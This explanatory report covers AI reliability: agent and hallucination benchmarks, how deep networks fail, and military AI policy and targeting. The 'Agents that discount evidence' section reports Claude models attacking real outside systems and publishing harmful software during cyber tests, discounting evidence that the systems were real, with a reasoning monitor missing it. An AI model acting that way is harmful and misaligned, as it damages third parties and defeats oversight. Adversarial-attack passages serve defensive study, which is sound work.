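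Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some were less accurate when a request was casually reworded.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Agents got better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail, which is the defect of version 1. On τ-bench, the main text reports better discrimination in recent models, but the detailed plots show that all the agents were severely overconfident and that, for most of them, confidence was no better than chance at identifying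 errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so a single task changes a model's accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used a single software setup per benchmark, and that a language model judged the safety violations. They did not test deliberate attacks. Newer models have come out since.

The study describes its metrics as independent of accuracy, but its overall predictability score, 1 minus the Brier score, rises with accuracy. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and always states its confidence as 0.8 scores 0.84. One that is right 95 percent of the time and always states 0.95 scores about 0.95, though neither agent can flag a failure.

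The other problem is that the agents rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a wrong refund would already have gone out. A supervisor can use such a rating to decide what to check, but not to predict a failure. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because ordinary users of commercial models cannot access the internal signals that other methods need.

### Guessing instead of declining

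A system that answers questions can hand over a case by stating that its answer is uncertain. Air Canada's chatbot instead told a customer, without signaling doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The firm replaced it in October 2026 with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000 questions. Its "hallucination rate" is

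wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals to answer).

The denominator contains every question that the model did not answer correctly, so the rate shows how often it gave a wrong answer when it should have declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these figures:

| Model | Published | Rate |
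|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11 percent means that it got just under 5 percent of all questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79 percent. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong. Fable therefore gave many more right answers than Carbon, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

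A new version can raise or lower the rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has a better overall score than GPT-6 Astra but guesses more often, and Carbon guesses more than Argon. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A user who has learned when to trust one version has to learn it again for the next.

### Is prediction without understanding enough?

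Wood argues that prediction may well be enough for the people who use a weapon. Armed forces have operated autonomous weapons for decades, including missiles that home in on radar signals. Their crews learn in training when a weapon will work and when it won't, and they don't need to know how to design or repair it.

Explanations would also be hard to use in combat. Nobody would read them if a weapon acted without supervision. A human supervisor may not have time to read a long explanation, and a short one may leave out the factor that matters. Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example involving heat maps, which mark the areas of an image that a classifier relied on. For a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map for a transverse flute.

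Wood's larger worry is that explanations could persuade commanders that anyone with general training can operate any such system. Wood instead recommends close teamwork between particular people and a particular system, like that between soldiers and the animals they work with. In Wood's view, explanations mainly help engineers design a system or find out why it went wrong.

One reason to require understanding as well as prediction is that predictions can come from observed failures alone. Operators know that the network fails in fog because someone has watched it fail there. If they don't know whether low contrast, glare or droplets on the lens caused the failures, they can't tell whether smoke, dust or snow will have the same effect. An engineer who knew that the cause was low contrast could add smoke and dusk to the list of dangerous conditions before anyone got hurt. Prediction without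 understanding relies on observation, so it has the limits described in the argument's third premise and does poorly with rare failures, changing conditions and opponents.

Holland Michel has since made a stronger claim, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in UNIDIR's announcement of another report, on data problems in such systems. That is too strong as a general rule, because testers can foresee some failures, such as those in fog. But a list of known failures will miss those that nobody has met yet, and UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also warns that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

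Wood's comparison with animals also has a weakness. A handler learns to predict a dog's behavior over years of working with it, but a software update can replace a network overnight.

Some demands for explanation have nothing to do with prediction. Borrowers and defendants may have a claim to reasons for decisions about them. The law of war raises its own questions about foreseeability. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), for example, raises the question of whether an attack can count as discriminating if nobody can explain the AI output behind it.

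On prediction, the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different people. A soldier or driver can work safely from a list of the conditions in which a system fails, without knowing why it fails. But someone has to draw up that list and judge whether it is complete. Observation may be enough for that when the conditions of use are stable and testers can sample them thoroughly, as in a factory yard. Otherwise, the certifier needs an account of why the system fails that also covers untested conditions, which is what Wood says explanations give designers.

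## How deep networks fail

The engineers of the braking controller could list its failure modes because they knew what each part did. Nobody can go through a network's weights in the same way, so researchers have built their list mostly from observed failures. The types below recur in very different networks, and ordinary testing on held-out examples tends to miss them all.

### Distribution shift

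Training lowers a network's average loss on one collection of examples but doesn't constrain how the network handles inputs unlike them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a network and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, as when snow covers a tank. In label shift, the proportions of the right answers change. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when an army starts carrying rockets in ordinary farm trucks.

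Label shift can ruin a detector that handles each kind of vehicle exactly as well as before. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95 percent of tanks and 5 percent of trucks. If half the vehicles are tanks, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the share is

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16,

so about five alarms in six are for trucks.

Held-back test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they don't show how a network performs when the data shift. Even a small shift can lower accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets by closely following the procedures used to create two standard image collections, and accuracy still dropped significantly. Larger shifts reduced accuracy more. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures on the news site Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank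 84 percent of the time, while the US military's Project Maven software did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow.

Developers now train networks on enormous collections of web images, which already include blur, noise and snow. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that this had made older tests too easy. They designed six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as covering a picture with stickers, and applied each at five strengths to pictures from 16 categories. One large network classified 99.8 percent of the clean pictures correctly but only 24.6 percent of those with stickers, and its best result on any distortion was 88.2 percent. After extra training on the distortions, it scored between 67.4 and 97.8 percent, so the distorted pictures still held enough information to be recognized.

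The best of the 58 networks in the study matched or beat the best of 19 human observers overall. But networks and people mostly made their mistakes on different pictures, so an operator can't tell which scenes a network will get wrong from how hard they look to a person.

Larger training collections have thus removed many known shifts, partly by including examples of them. Some familiar shifts still reduce accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur like that of frosted glass lowered one widely used network's accuracy by 9.4 percent. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that look unusual or don't fit the scene. Ten models that process both images and text did notably worse on these questions. That result doesn't show how often such errors occur in use, because Lin and colleagues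 selected the images by finding objects that other networks matched poorly to their names.

### Shortcut learning

A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the snow behind bears in photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Using either the background or the object can reduce the training loss, and the background is often easier to learn.

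Networks can also rely on cues that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard collection of training photographs using 22 combinations of settings. They assigned one combination to each category and varied how often a picture got its category's combination instead of a random one. When the link between category and settings was strong, the network became less accurate on ordinary photographs but more accurate on test photographs with the same link. A test set that shares the accidental cue therefore gives higher scores to networks that depend on it more. An army that photographs its own tanks with one camera and the enemy's with another would create the same problem.

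In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well pneumonia detectors perform at other hospitals. Later work cites the study as an example of a network relying on which hospital an X-ray came from.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, looked for a similar fault in current commercial models. They used software to replace the lesion, such as a polyp, with plausible tissue in 219 images. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether each image showed the lesion. The models were right on 83 to 89 percent of the images with a lesion,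 but they still reported one on 41 to 62 percent of the images from which it had been erased. No model reported a lesion when the image was blank, so the wording of the question alone did not produce the answer.

Part of the effect comes from imperfect erasures. Specialists who didn't know which images were edited judged only 20 of the 36 erasures to be free of the finding. On those 20, the nine models still reported it 43 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 32 to 56). Accuracy on unaltered images can't reveal this fault, because a lesion and its usual surrounding tissue appear together in them.

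Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6 percent of the lesions that had been erased. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, it was no better than the model they started from at telling frames with a polyp from frames without one. Only a later version, also trained on unedited images, did better on unedited pairs.

### Underspecification

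Training on the same data can produce different networks. Many networks can get 76 percent of a set of pictures right, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on the usual test. Which one it returns depends on chance, for instance on the random starting weights.

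Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the seed of the random number generator. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on clean pictures did not detectably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

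The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

Shortcuts alone don't explain such a spread. If the data made the network rely on a misleading cue, every copy would have the same defect. The copies are by definition equal on the usual test, so it can't distinguish them. Newer models also differ in ways that can't be seen from their accuracy. Gurram and colleagues' nine models were within 6 percentage points of each other on images with a lesion but about 20 points apart on images with the lesion erased. These models are different products, though, not copies from one procedure.

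Retraining on identical data with a new seed therefore counts as an update, and the developer has to test the result again.

### Adversarial examples

The deliberate change in an adversarial example is often imperceptible. A single neuron shows how so small a change can cause an error. Suppose it adds up 100,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by

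100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10.

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only

√100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03.

A deep network has many layers of neurons, but it often responds to small input changes much as a single neuron does. Random testing misses the errors these changes can cause because random noise almost never lines up with the weights. An attacker can use the weights to calculate a change that causes an error, or calculate one on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target. For some networks, engineers can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer.

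Attacks can also work through a camera. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, though they worked every time against certain functions. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

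Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to how cars store detected signs. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the result until it passes that spot, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed every time the camera could detect it. If each of 20 independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.9, the sign stays hidden with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Storing detections helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. If each of 20 attempts has only a 10 percent chance, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Successive camera frames are not independent, but storing detections still makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. A certifier who relied on the error rate of the network alone would have misjudged both attacks.

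### Confident error on unfamiliar inputs

A network would be easier to use safely if it reported low confidence whenever an input was unlike its training data. Often it does the opposite. Many networks with two possible answers convert a score z into a confidence

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With the common function that passes positive sums and blocks negative ones, the score z eventually changes linearly as the input moves away from the training examples. If z is 2 at a distance of 10 and grows in proportion, it is 20 at a distance of 100. The confidence then rises from 0.88 to 0.999999998, even though the network was trained on no examples that far away.

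Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods meant to report their own uncertainty. They used artificial data, with two measurements per case, so that the true probabilities were known. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test set, but the four deep learning methods nearly always reported an uncertainty close to zero for cases far from the training data. Two of the four were ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is meant to serve as a warning. The other two methods, which do not use networks, usually became less certain far from the training data, but such methods are hard to apply to data as complex as images.

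Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalizing from such simple data, but their experiment shows why a good calibration score can't rule out the problem. Few test cases lie far from the training data, so those cases barely affect the average.

Current models recognize some unusable inputs. All nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested responded to a blank image with a request for a better one. But when they received plausible images with the lesion missing, they reported something that wasn't there.

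### Common-mode failure

If an armed force sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, an average of ten will fail per mission, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, more than 20 drones will fail on fewer than one mission in 500, and the chance that all of them fail is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If every failure comes from one shared cause, all 1,000 drones will fail on one mission in 100, and none will fail on the rest.

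Even when a shared cause contributes little to each drone's failure probability, it accounts for most of the risk of losing all the drones. If it contributes a tenth, all the drones fail together on about one mission in 1,000.

Copies of a network are especially prone to failing together. Tires from one factory wear out at different times, but copies with the same weights respond identically to the same picture, and similar fog or camouflage can mislead them all at once. A test flight can easily hide this danger. If a shared cause makes all 1,000 drones fail in 1 flight out of 100, each of the other 99 flights produces 1,000 successes and no failures. Because the cause affects every drone, each flight counts as one trial. An engineer who instead treats a successful flight as 1,000 independent trials and applies the 3/n rule gets an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, when the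 true rate is 1 percent.

Buying networks from several companies may protect against errors less than it seems to. Gurram and colleagues' test also included 288 unedited images without an annotated lesion. On 26 of them, at least seven of the nine commercial models reported a finding. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than two such images would be expected, even if every model reported findings at 31 percent, the highest rate among the nine. Some of the reports may have been correct, since an image can show an abnormality that nobody marked. Otherwise, the same images probably cause errors in several models.

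### Agents that discount evidence

Language-model agents can also fail over a long series of actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the tests, a model had to retrieve hidden information from a practice computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

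The four incidents comprised seven runs. Four were runs of Claude Opus 4.7, and in all four the model attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's. All four copies made the same mistaken assumption about what the exercise allowed.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake by restarting the model from points in the record and changing the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that received the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to interpret them as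 coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

The case resembles concept shift, because an action that is harmless in a closed exercise does damage on the open internet. But concept shift alone doesn't explain the failure, since the model received evidence of the change and gave it little weight.

Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release, which never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. One type of monitor that checks a model's written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated, the same error that caused the model to fail.

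In a simulated version of the scenario, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Such incidents appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million records of model activity found no others of similar severity.

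### Can the list be complete?

A classical failure-mode analysis aims to list every way a system can fail, and engineers finish it when they have gone through every part. They cannot finish an analysis of a deep network this way, because a single weight has no function of its own that could fail.

The broad types of failure may already cover most future cases. Anthropic considers its incidents severe cases of known behavior, not a new kind. But a certifier also needs to know the conditions that trigger each failure. The term "distribution shift" does not specify snow, stickers or a fifth type of camera, and nobody can list every way the world may differ from the training data. Anthropic expects that its own tests still have gaps.

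A partial list of failure modes is still useful, because engineers can rank them by severity and likelihood and test the worst first. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ranked individual images by their predicted risk of causing errors when photographed again from a screen or a print. They based the predictions on how 44 classifiers responded to artificially corrupted versions of each image. Under mild conditions, testing the riskiest 20 percent of the images found 67 percent of the failures for screens and 45 percent for prints, compared with about 20 percent for a random fifth. The method finds more failures with limited testing, but it still missed many, and it only ranks failures under conditions that someone thought to test.

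Engineers can also contain a known failure mode. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an attempt to remove traces of the hospital from the features that a network extracts from tissue images. The discrimination score for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, where 0.5 is chance, while the score for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the survey, a network may encode a cue without relying on it, so engineers should first vary the cue and check whether the network's answers change.

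Other safeguards work even if nobody knows the failure mode. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing about biased reasoning. A drone with a range of 20 kilometers can't hit a town 50 kilometers away, whatever sends it off course, but it can still hit the wrong vehicle within its range. To limit that risk, engineers need to know what makes its network mistake one vehicle for another.

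## Foreseeable effects: weapons and military decision aids

A commander must judge whether an attack is lawful before sending out such a drone. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both are predictions, assessed by what the commander could know at the time. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also bans weapons that attackers cannot aim at a specific military target, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify what they are about to hit.

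An error rate informs only part of this judgment because, like the miss rate of the two emergency brakes, it doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. A commander who knows that a target recognition system mistakes ambulances for troop carriers can keep it away from hospitals, but one who knows only that it errs in 2 percent of engagements may approve its use near a hospital. The law sets no permitted error rate and doesn't demand perfection. A commander who acts reasonably on the available information may not have broken the law even if civilians die, so it falls to the people who test and buy the weapon to find out which targets it misidentifies.

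An average failure rate is even less useful when an enemy can adapt. A target recognizer that fails in 1 percent of trials, always because a certain kind of netting covers the target, will fail half the time once the enemy puts that netting over half its vehicles.

Battle data also differ from test data. On a test range, testers know every vehicle and their colleagues play the enemy. In the figures cited earlier, snow halved the accuracy of Project Maven's software, even though snow is easy to foresee. Enemy decoys are harder to prepare for, because test data can't include pictures of decoys that haven't been built yet.

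An error in a weapon or decision aid may kill soldiers on the attacker's own side, or start or widen a war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles because it had misclassified sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An automated response would have taken the number of missiles into account only if a designer had included that check.

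### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army system for defending against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It did not use deep learning. It used criteria that engineers had written to classify the objects its radar tracked, and it could fire automatically or wait for a person's approval.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. A descending Tornado could meet the classification criteria because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have used. The aircraft's electronic identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained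 on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms, and had about a minute to decide. On April 2, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that the army had taught operators to trust the software. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the task force estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system makes a fatal mistake on one such occasion in a million, it will make two on average in two million. Nine of the eleven targets in these figures were missiles, and two, or 18 percent, were friendly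 aircraft. Because real missiles were so rare, a very low error rate per aircraft produced a high share of wrong shots, which is the effect of label shift described earlier.

Investigators could read the classification criteria, explain why the Tornado had met them, and recommend tighter ones. A network trained to classify radar tracks has no written criteria. If it misclassified an aircraft, investigators could reproduce the error by running the same track again, but they would not know what else the network might mistake for a missile.

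### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The current version is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of their technology.

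| Category | Who selects the target | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator selects individual targets or a specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but the operator can stop it before damage becomes unacceptable | Required, except for certain defenses of bases, vehicles and ships against equipment |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, without further action by the operator | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

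A specific group means, for example, a particular formation of tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. A drone that searches for and attacks any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, while a drone that attacks a column chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. Both could use the same network and fail in the same ways, but only the autonomous one needs senior approval.

The central requirement is that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". They must therefore be predictable even against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Weapons must also complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input from the operator. The geographic limit is new, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the leader of the group that drafted the 2012 version.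 Limits on time and area, like a drone's range, bound the harm a weapon can do even if nobody understands its network.

A Department of Defense directive counts jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. A weapon that mistakes a wooden decoy for a tank and attacks it has therefore failed, even if no component broke. The term "unintended engagement" covers force against the wrong people or objects and unacceptable damage around intended targets. Minimizing failures means reducing such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, although aviation regulators give one for airliners. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

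The directive also treats a weapon's AI differently from the rest of the weapon. One official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for everything except the AI. For the AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that implement the Pentagon's ethical principles, and the Pentagon's chief AI office issues guidance on testing. This division is consistent with the specification problem that Redman and colleagues raised.

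The 2012 version of the directive stated that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. The 2023 version states that these measures will "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work as anticipated. But a statement of confidence needs two numbers, a limit on the failure rate and the degree of confidence in that limit. The directive gives neither, though it ties the amount of evidence to the possible consequences of an error. Its section on testing also still begins with the aim to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

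The directive requires new tests after any change made since the first operational tests, to show that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires separate tests for each new "operating state", which suits a weapon with modes such as search, track and fire. But retraining a neural network can change what the weapon fires at without changing its modes, so the requirement to retest after any change matters more for these weapons. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This helps against an enemy who adapts, but each reprogramming weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

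Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. They check, among other things, that a monitoring system is in place and that the tests covered realistic conditions. A substantial change in the algorithms, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review. Patriot's role in 2003, defending against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, would qualify for an exemption from this review, but not from testing.

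In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The weapon must still be tested, but the senior officials no longer have to check the results. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, to report every year until 2029 on autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, and to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

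### Legal reviews, British rules and the UN talks

Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but its own directives require a legal review when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

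Lawyers who review a conventional bomb can rely on measurements of its accuracy and blast radius. To review a weapon that selects targets with a neural network, they need to know which objects the network may confuse, in which surroundings, and whether a commander could tell when it does. If the engineers have measured only average accuracy, the lawyers have to rely on that figure. Article 36 in effect applies the argument's first premise to weapons by requiring the state to assess the harm before use. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and states rarely publish their reviews.

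Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in 2024. It covers AI throughout defense, including planning tools and office software, while Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It builds on five ethical principles, which require that AI be demonstrably reliable and that the relevant people understand its outputs well enough for their role. JSP 936 makes named senior officers responsible for applying the rules, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes their first years of work. Britain has also ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this wording leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case.

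No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force in December 2026. States have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that want a ban, but the US government does not support one. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. A group of government experts has since worked on a text, with a mandate to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Even a protocol adopted there could not be in force yet, because protocols to this convention take effect six months after 20 states accept them.

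Predictability is central to these talks. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Many states similarly favor banning weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or control and regulating the rest. Such a ban would depend on the same evidence that weapon reviewers lack, since someone would have to show whether it covers a particular network.

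### The strategy of January 2026

US policy has shifted toward adopting AI faster. In January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Under it, officials must measure how fast AI tools enter service and make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release.

Thirty days allow enough testing for some uses. If testers run 100 trials a day and see no failures, the 3,000 trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble the war. That may be enough for software that drafts supply orders for a person to check. For software that helps to choose thousands of targets, it would still allow several wrong targets.

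The strategy also calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The closing words suggest that testing is itself one of the obstacles, though the sentence, read literally, could mean removing obstacles to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

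A waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not remove the duty to test, but the board appears able to waive that duty too, because the directive is department policy. It is unclear whether Congress would be notified, because the notification law refers to waivers issued under the directive. The board cannot waive the statute that requires operational testing of major weapons before full production, but that statute may not cover smaller programs and software updates.

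*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers early and testing repeatedly, partly on detailed simulations. The Pentagon's rules for its largest weapons programs mostly omitted these practices. All 13 of GAO's recommendations remained open in March 2026. A later audit, described in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), warned that faster fielding could outpace the independent office that judges whether new weapons work.

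In October GAO published a rare look at individual Pentagon AI projects. It surveyed officials responsible for ten of the more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

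The answers about monitoring are more worrying than the six teams' reports of risks, because monitoring is how a commander would learn that conditions had changed. Every such project has risks, and those six teams had looked for them. Some projects were at an early stage, however, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The sample is also small. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. The Pentagon agreed to clarify who oversees responsible AI and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.

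The number of autonomous weapons may soon grow quickly. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by January 7 and have the command begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. The new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is passed. The memo's description of the mission emphasizes scale, low cost and rapid adaptation.

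A Senate bill, S. 4697, addresses responsibility for such weapons. It defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it before then.

### AI and targeting in Iran

The largest test of military AI so far began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

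Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, brings intelligence and strike planning together on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists computer vision and generative AI among its functions. One of the language models it uses is Anthropic's Claude. Maven is a decision aid, and people approve the strikes. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so such software can shape thousands of attacks without the senior review that one autonomous drone would need.

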